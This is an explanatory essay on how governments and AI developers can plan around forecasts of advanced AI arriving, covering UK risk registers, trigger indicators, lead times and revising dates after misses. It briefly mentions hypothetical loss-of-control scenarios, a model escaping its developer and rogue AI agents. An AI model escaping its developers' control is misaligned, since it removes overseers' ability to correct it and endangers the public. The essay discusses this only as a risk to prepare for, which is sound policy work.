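The two-year rule would therefore cover an AI-assisted cyberattack, and the five-year rule would presumably cover an accident in which a company lost control of its model. The government published the latest register in July 2026, so the two periods end in July 2028 and July 2031. Take-Off begins after the two-year period ends, but the arrival date in *AI 2027* falls within both periods.

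The reported floor matches the threshold officials used in 2014 and 2016, a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years. The 2025 register's likelihood scale has no equivalent figure. Officials discount "highly unlikely variations" of each risk, and give the lowest score, 1 out of 5, to anything with less than a 0.2% chance.

Even the old floor would probably not exclude an AI emergency. Suppose expert-level AI has a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and, if it arrives, a 10% chance that losing control of it causes a national emergency within the assessment period. The combined chance is 2.5%, which would score 3 out of 5. If the chances are instead 8% and 1%, the combined chance is 0.08%, which would get the lowest score but is still 16 times the old five-year floor.

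### AI as a chronic risk

How the government classifies AI is a bigger obstacle than either rule. The Cabinet Office (2023) narrowed the 2023 register to acute risks, which are discrete events that may need an emergency response, but officials treat AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually damages the economy, security or way of life.

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, lists AI as one of 26 chronic risks. The Cabinet Office and GO-Science used workshops and existing government scenarios instead of the usual likelihood scores, which they considered less effective for problems that last for years and affect many systems. This method suits a gradual loss of jobs or a slow decline in trust, but is much less suited to a sudden crisis, such as a model escaping from its developer.

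The government partly recognises this. In the 2025 register it said that advances in AI had implications for both chronic and acute risks, although its examples were misinformation and weaker economic competitiveness. Under the method in the 2026 guide, the officials responsible for each acute risk must show how AI could make it worse. Those who assess cyberattacks, for example, must consider that AI makes attacks faster and easier to launch. But this requirement covers AI only where it could worsen a risk already on the list.

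In February 2026, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis was asked in Parliament whether the next national register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. He did not promise to include them, but said that the national register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that DSIT's own AI risk register covered loss of control (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The government tracks AI risk in a departmental register separate from the national one, but hospitals and others who would have to respond to an AI emergency may not see it, and so could not use it to prepare. For each acute risk in the national register, officials write a reasonable worst case, score its likelihood and impact, and list what a response would require. Local emergency planners and businesses use this information.

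### What each approach leaves out

GO-Science describes possible futures but does not work out what the government would need to be able to do in each. The national register sets out those capabilities for acute risks but classes AI as a chronic risk. Neither gives the probability that advanced AI will arrive by a particular date, so a department that wanted to apply the newsvendor rule would have to find its own forecast.

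The government has not yet turned AI scenarios into a list of things it must be able to do. Mengesha and colleagues think the best existing way to do this is through the National Capabilities Assessment, in which the Cabinet Office tests the government's ability to respond to emergencies. The 2026 assessment covered 23 capabilities, but the government has not named a body to work out what AI would require across departments. When Mengesha and colleagues compared their crisis scenarios with GO-Science's five futures, every crisis fitted at least two of the futures, although most fitted Take-Off better than Slow Burn. The government could therefore start the list from its own scenarios without agreeing on which future is most likely.

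The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has also suggested that officials assess how vulnerable the country is to each acute risk, including whether existing protections work and how quickly the risk could develop. This would help with AI because officials can check whether anyone has the authority to shut down a data centre even if they don't know when they will need that authority.

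### Where British money has gone

The effect on preparation is clearer in biological security. Defence Online (2026) reports funding of about £1bn for health protection alongside the new pandemic strategy, and £1.83bn for a network of biosecurity centres. Departments also have medium-term commitments due by 2028. Outsiders can check whether the money was spent and the centres opened.

Britain has also put new money into AI, including funding in the 2026 Budget for the National Agentic Security Unit. The unit deals with rogue AI agents, which fits Take-Off well, but a government could set up such a unit in response to real incidents without having read any scenario. The funding therefore shows that Britain is preparing for some AI emergencies, but not that it is doing so because of scenarios or that officials have adopted an early arrival date.

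### Attention in the United States

*AI 2027* reached US Vice President JD Vance within weeks of its publication. He told *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it, but his remark doesn't show that the scenario had any effect on preparation.

Two months later, the White House published an AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. Mengesha and colleagues cite it as an example of a government updating its plans for responding to incidents. Ordinary cyberattacks would have been reason enough for that update, though the officials who wrote it may also have been thinking of *AI 2027*. GO-Science says American policy has moved from prioritising safety to prioritising growth. *AI 2027* could even have encouraged this shift. In its plot China is close behind the United States, and some readers might conclude that America should go faster, rather than that both countries should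 slow down.

The AI Futures Project also runs tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies responding to a developing crisis. It held about 25 while writing *AI 2027*. An official who takes part might discover that nobody in her department could order a data centre to shut down. Her department is better prepared only if she then gets somebody to draft the order, so the number of officials who attend is a poor measure of the exercises' effect.

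Britain's Home Defence Programme shows how a government can connect an exercise to its plans. In 2027, according to Defence Online, ministers and hundreds of officials will practise responding to hybrid attacks. The Cabinet Office is also revising the War Books, classified crisis plans it last updated in 2004, as part of the programme. If the exercise reveals a gap, officials can fix it in an up-to-date plan.

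The clearest American change is in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, in which Congress required the Defense Department to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee. The committee must study how AI more advanced than any existing system might develop, and how the department should adopt and govern it. This legal duty is stronger evidence that AI scenarios have entered government planning than a politician having read one. However, Congress asked the committee to look at several time horizons and did not choose an early date as the baseline. The committee's advice also has to reach budgets and orders before the department is any better prepared.

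### Developers' target dates

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in October 2025 that the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and warned that it might fail. The target date falls within even the two-year period used in Britain's latest risk register.

A developer's target is a different kind of evidence from an outsider's forecast. A company that sets a target for 2028 is trying to meet that date as well as predict it. The company knows more about its unreleased models than outsiders do, and it can move staff and computing power to the project. But it may choose an ambitious date to motivate employees or impress investors.

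The target alone does not give a probability. If a company meets half of such targets, March 2028 is roughly its median date. If it meets one in five, March 2028 is closer to its 20th percentile.

A planner can still learn something from the announcement. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance of an automated researcher by March 2028. She also thinks OpenAI would have an 80% chance of announcing this target if the date were achievable, and a 60% chance if it were not. Her estimate should then rise to about 47%, which is 0.4 × 0.8 divided by the sum of 0.4 × 0.8 and 0.6 × 0.6. If she thinks the company would announce the same target either way, her estimate should not change. She should also avoid counting the target twice, since outside forecasters may already have taken it into account.

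The target is much stronger evidence about what OpenAI should prepare for. If the company is trying to build an automated researcher by March 2028, its safeguards have to work by then, even if outsiders think the date unlikely. OpenAI would have to start work by September 2026 on any safeguard that takes 18 months to develop. A regulator could ask the company which safeguards it needs and when work on each began, and would learn from the answers whether the date affects the company's safety work as well as its research.

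AI companies' safety frameworks usually tie action to capability thresholds instead of dates. Mengesha and colleagues point out that this settles who will act and how, without anyone having to predict when a model will cross a threshold. They also note that the thresholds differ between companies and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

A plan without dates still has to account for lead time. If a model crosses a threshold in January and the safeguard won't be ready until June, the company must either stop using the model or use it for five months without the safeguard. To avoid that choice, it needs at least a rough forecast of when the threshold will matter. The "anytime" approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* depends on such a forecast.

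## Revising the baseline, and what a missed date costs

An organisation that adopts an early baseline will probably see its date pass without the predicted event. If there is a 25% chance that expert-level AI arrives by the end of 2027, there is a 75% chance that the planners will begin 2028 with a response team and some emergency powers but without expert-level AI. Critics will want the funding returned, but whether it should be depends on how likely expert-level AI is to arrive in the following years.

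### After a date passes

Ord's Forethought article split Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast by presidential term. If the current term ends and the forecast AI has not arrived, that term's 28% drops to zero and the other three figures must be rescaled to total 100%. Dividing each by 0.72 gives the third column of the table. The last column repeats the calculation for the case where the next term also ends without the AI arriving.

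| Period of arrival | March 2026 | If the current term passes | If the next term passes too |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | – | – |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 49% | – |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% | 18% | 35% |
| Later | 24% | 33% | 65% |

The chance for the next term rises from 35% to 49%, while the median moves from 2030 to just after January 2033. A newspaper could accurately report both that the forecast had slipped by about three years and that the next four years now looked riskier.

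Some slippage is normal. If an event has a 20% chance of happening each year, its median always falls in the fourth year from now, however long people have already waited. Kokotajlo's record looked like this for a while. According to the AI Futures Project, his median for AGI was 2027 in December 2022, about four and a half years away, and December 2030 in January 2026, almost five years away. A steady yearly chance would produce that pattern, but so would a forecaster who is always too early by the same amount. (Over a longer period his dates moved much closer. In 2018 his median was around 2070.)

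### Whom to trust after a miss

The table assumes that Kokotajlo's distribution is correct, but a missed date is also evidence about how far to trust him. Suppose a planner trusts Kokotajlo and a sceptic equally, and the sceptic gave the predicted event a 5% chance of happening in the current term. Kokotajlo put the chance of the term passing without it at 72%, and the sceptic put it at 95%. If the term does pass without it, the planner should trust them in the ratio of 72 to 95, which is 43% to 57%.

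The shift is small because Kokotajlo also thought a quiet term was likely. If he had given a 90% chance of arrival, trust in him would have fallen from 50% to about 10%.

Suppose the sceptic also gave 10% to the next term. The planner's average for that term rises from 22.5% before the miss to 27% after it, even though the planner now trusts the sceptic more. If the only news is that AI has not arrived, the chance for a later period cannot fall, because the planner divides it by the chance that AI would not have arrived by now. It can fall only if the planner learns something else, such as that progress has stalled.

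Forecasts of intermediate steps provide that kind of evidence. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but expresses regret that the company did not also predict intermediate steps. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance that AI will triple the pace of research by the end of 2027, and another gives 20%. If the tripling doesn't happen, a reader who had trusted them equally would now give the first 27% of their trust and the second 73%. That is a much bigger shift than the quiet term produced, and it comes a year earlier.

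A missed date therefore does not by itself justify standing down. Suppose a response team costs £10m a year and would prevent a loss of £100m. It is worth keeping if the chance of arrival in the coming year is above 10%. On Kokotajlo's distribution, that chance rises from about 11% to 15% after January 2029, so the agency should keep the team. For the planner who also listens to the sceptic, the chance rises from about 6% to about 8% after the miss. Both figures are below 10%, so this planner should not have set up the team.

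### Triggers and the evidence of late 2026

Planners can also revise the baseline before its date if an agreed trigger occurs. Sarma and colleagues give two examples: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise the assumptions behind their longer-timeline scenarios.

The evidence on whether AI can complete software projects varies with the kind of project. METR updated its time-horizon chart in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them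 useful. Naam's data on real work at OpenAI and Google support the same conclusion. AI might therefore complete a three-week project with an automatic check at the end long before it could handle one in which the client keeps changing the requirements. A planner who uses this trigger has to specify which kind of project counts.

Evidence on the automation of research comes mainly from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which suggested that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This figure alone isn't enough to work out how much of the research AI was doing. In Kwa's model, automating a share f of the tasks multiplies the rate of progress by (1/(1 − f))^α, where α measures how much additional labour helps. A factor of 1.7 therefore means that AI does 41% of the tasks if α is 1, which is below the trigger, but 65% if α is 0.5, which is well above it.

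According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assisted their research and did little of it entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. In informal polls, employees estimated that AI sped up their own work by as much as twelve times. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because an individual's speed-up can differ from the company's.

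The share of research that AI does may also be the wrong measure to watch. Sarma and colleagues point out that companies might have to automate more and more research just to maintain the present pace of progress. If ideas became twice as hard to find while AI doubled each researcher's output, the share would pass 50% but progress would not speed up. A trigger based on the pace of progress avoids this problem, but outsiders cannot check the pace when the company has redacted most of the important evidence.

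### When a test runs out of hard tasks

A test stops working as a trigger once models can complete nearly all of it. Sarma and colleagues describe how this happened to MMLU, which tests expert knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Many leading models then clustered in the high 80s, where the test could barely distinguish them.

METR's time horizon has the same difficulty. If the longest tasks in a set take a person 30 hours and a model completes almost all of the tasks, the model's horizon could be 40 hours or 400. A planner whose trigger is a horizon of 120 hours, or three working weeks, would not know whether the model had reached it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe METR's new tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

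Adding longer tasks helps, but timing people on tasks that take weeks is expensive. Newsroom America describes the lengths of METR's new tasks as estimates. If the horizon doubles every four months, an estimate that is off by a factor of two moves the trigger date by four months. That error is tolerable if the trigger leads to a meeting, but much less so if it shuts down a data centre.

Using several measures reduces the risk of relying on a bad one. Suppose there are three independent indicators, each with an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 20% chance of a false alarm. If planners act only when at least two indicate a change, the chance of detection rises to about 90% and that of a false alarm falls to about 10%. Real indicators are not independent, because most rely on tasks that a computer can check. Planners should therefore include at least one of a different kind, such as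 how often staff have to correct the AI in ordinary work.

### Triggers and lead time

A trigger has to come early enough for the response to be ready. Suppose a government wants a safeguard in place by the time AI can complete four-week projects, which take a person 160 hours, and the safeguard takes a year to build. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it will double three times in that year. The government therefore has to start building when AI can complete 20-hour tasks, an eighth of 160 hours, because waiting for four-week projects would make the safeguard a year late.

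For inspectors who take three years to train, the same calculation gives nine doublings and a trigger of about 19 minutes, a level AI passed long ago. Triggers are therefore useful for quick measures, but a government has to start slow ones based on a forecast. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge this limit, warning that if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, planners may have to make their most important decisions before the evidence is clear.

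### Who decides, and how often

A trigger could start a response automatically or only require someone to reconsider the plan. Sarma and colleagues advise against treating indicators as automatic "trip wires". AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that researchers designed to last for years, without dramatic changes in policy. People found it hard to specify thresholds in advance and disagreed about what they meant once AI crossed them. In a recent case, Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra's view that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", but her view does not oblige the company to do anything.

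Leaving every decision open also has a drawback, because officials can always find a reason to wait. A reasonable compromise is for a trigger to start minor measures automatically and require a decision on major ones within, say, three weeks. Officials could then start drafting emergency powers at once, while a minister decided whether to ask parliament for them.

Sarma and colleagues say annual reviews would be too slow if AI advances as fast as the short forecasts suggest. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reviews and about 70% between quarterly ones. But quarterly updates can run late. Lifland and colleagues published their second-quarter forecast in August, partly because the team had been busy finishing *AI 2040*.

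A government could give the quarterly work to a small technical team that does not depend on the AI companies. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, and think senior officials will have to direct how forecasts are used in plans. One named official should therefore receive the team's figures and decide whether to change the baseline. Everyone else can largely ignore the news, and Ord recommends that people who take long timelines seriously spend less time following daily developments in AI.

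The official should not change the plan every time a forecast moves. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November, then moved earlier in his later forecasts. A department that followed him would have cancelled and restarted the same projects within two years. It is better to write down in advance the probability below which each measure is not worthwhile. If a hedge is worth taking above 4% and a bet above 25%, a fall from 20% to 12% changes neither decision.

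### The headlines of January 2026

When the AI Futures Project moved its *AI 2027* dates later, several news outlets treated the change as a retreat. The project lists the coverage, including the Guardian's headline, "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) called the forecast a deadline. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "doomsayer" who was rethinking when humanity would end.

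The AI Futures Project replied that the Guardian and others had compared two different statistics: the most likely year from April 2025, and the date the new model produced when every input was set to its median. The outlets had also attributed the second date to Kokotajlo, although it came from Lifland's more cautious inputs. Kokotajlo's own median had moved by about two years, from 2028 to 2030. Lifland told AXRP that the most likely year was still around 2028 or 2029, and that Kokotajlo still gave a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. The team accepted some of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year.

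In November the forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved to 2027. An agency that disbanded its response team because of the January headlines would have been trying to rehire the same people ten months later.

Ord writes in Forethought that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. Many heard of *AI 2027* from outlets that reported it as a precise prediction. If the year passes quietly, they may dismiss everyone who worries about AI, including people who never mentioned 2027. He thinks that by 2035, those working on catastrophic risks could have lost much of their influence as a result. A government that named the year would have a similar problem, because it needs the public to believe its next warning.

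### Whether the story should have used a later year

Some critics think the authors should have set the scenario in 2029 or 2030, between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians at the time. An uneventful 2027 would then have done them little harm, and the later year would have been closer to what the team as a whole expected.

Putting a later year in the title would have reduced the risk of embarrassment less than it seems. Kokotajlo gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, which left an 80% chance of a miss. On his March 2026 distribution, the chance of a miss was still 73% for 2028 and 50% for 2030. Getting it below 25% would have required a title like *AI 2037*, and few readers would then have felt any need to prepare this decade.

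AI 2027 kept its date because the team thought 2027 was the most likely year and because redating the story would have taken a lot of work. Lifland told AXRP that many readers focused on dates, more than the team had expected, partly because of the name. On balance he was pleased, because many people realised that advanced AI could come quickly, though some fixated on exactly 2027 or were annoyed that it was not the median forecast.

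This is a fair defence of a story whose authors wanted people to notice an early risk. It is a weaker defence of putting the same year on a government plan, because the plan has to remain credible in 2028 and officials can change its date without having to rewrite a story. The damage from missing the date will also depend on what AI is doing at the end of 2027. Few people will care that the story was a year or two early if AI is visibly transforming research by then. If progress has stalled, putting 2029 in the title would only have delayed the complaints.

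### Races and rushed policy

A more serious objection is that early dates change what governments and companies do, sometimes for the worse. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which can speed up the development they predict. Their example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The chip industry adopted it as a shared schedule, and Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. If companies and governments treated 2027 as a deadline for winning, the forecast could speed up AI development in the same way.

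Planning for an early date can also favour policies that backfire later. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions slow Chinese developers for as long as they depend on American technology, but also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. Ord says in Forethought that the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls, but was focused on shorter timelines. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years to catch up.

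Suppose the controls help if AI arrives before January 2033 and do harm if it arrives later. Kokotajlo's March distribution gives 63% to the first case and 37% to the second, so the controls are worthwhile unless the harm would be more than 1.7 times the benefit. Ord's median is 2038, so on his distribution the controls are worthwhile only if the benefit would be larger than the harm. An official who looked only at 2027 would overlook the case in which the controls do harm.

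One reply to the race objection is that an early date can also be a reason to slow down. *AI 2040*, by the same researchers as *AI 2027*, draws that conclusion. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it proposes slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries. Believing in short timelines therefore does not commit anyone to racing, though a government that fears its rival may well decide to race.

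A planner can check whether each measure makes sense for arrival in 2035 as well as 2027. This helps more than keeping the date quiet, because the companies are already working to early dates of their own. Response teams and incident drills pass the check easily. Policies that provoke another country or are hard to reverse often fail it, and the planner should then require a much higher probability of early arrival before adopting them.

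### Crowding out slow work

An early baseline can also prevent long projects from ever starting. Suppose AI has an 11% chance of arriving each year, and a government is considering a six-year training programme. The programme has about a 50% chance of finishing before AI arrives. If the government decides that this is too low and reconsiders a year later, the chance will still be about 50%. It could keep postponing the programme for a decade, even though each delay seemed reasonable at the time.

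Ord thinks people working on AI risk already undervalue projects that take five years or more. Starting such projects and then cancelling them whenever forecasts shorten is also a mistake. Sarma and colleagues warn that stopping and starting harms research programmes and training, whose benefits build up over time, and recommend supporting them continuously whatever the timeline.

The government can keep the early baseline and avoid both mistakes if it uses the baseline to choose which quick measures to have ready and sets aside a separate share of the budget for slow ones. If that share is 30%, officials should be free at the quarterly review to move money among the measures in the other 70%, but not to take from the 30%. They could reconsider the split every two or three years, or after a very large change in the evidence. If AI does arrive in 2027, though, most of what the 30% funds will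 come too late to help.

### How to word the date

Many arguments about missed dates start because the forecast was vaguely worded. Ord quotes two statements from early 2025 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In January Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". A month later he described AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as possibly arriving by 2026 or 2027 and almost certain by 2030. "Possibly" could mean 10% or 60%. Redwood Research had to write its own testable definition of Anthropic's "powerful AI" before it could estimate a probability. Using that definition, it put the chance of arrival by early 2027 at about 6%.

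A bad version of a planning date would be:

> AGI will arrive in 2027, so every department must be ready by then.

This gives no definition and no probability, and it treats the forecast and the ready date as the same thing. If 2027 passes quietly, both will look wrong. A better version would be:

> In December 2026, we put the chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027 at about one in four. We will have a response team ready by then, because we think being late would be at least three times as bad as being early. We expect 2027 to end without such AI. If it does, we will keep the team for 2028 unless the chance of arrival that year is below 10%. We are also training inspectors for the end of 2029, and will review these figures every three months.

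In this version, the department says in advance that the early scenario probably won't happen on schedule, so an uneventful 2027 doesn't contradict what it said. It also says what would lead it to disband the team, so that officials don't keep the team forever out of habit.

The careful version may persuade fewer people to act. Suppose the blunt version would bring £40m of benefits if AI arrived by the end of 2027, but would cost £20m if it did not, because people would ignore the next warning. At a 25% chance of arrival, the blunt version loses £5m on average. If the careful version would bring £30m of benefits but cost £4m after a missed date, it gains £4.5m on average. Journalists will probably quote one sentence of either version, so the probability should be in the same sentence as the year.
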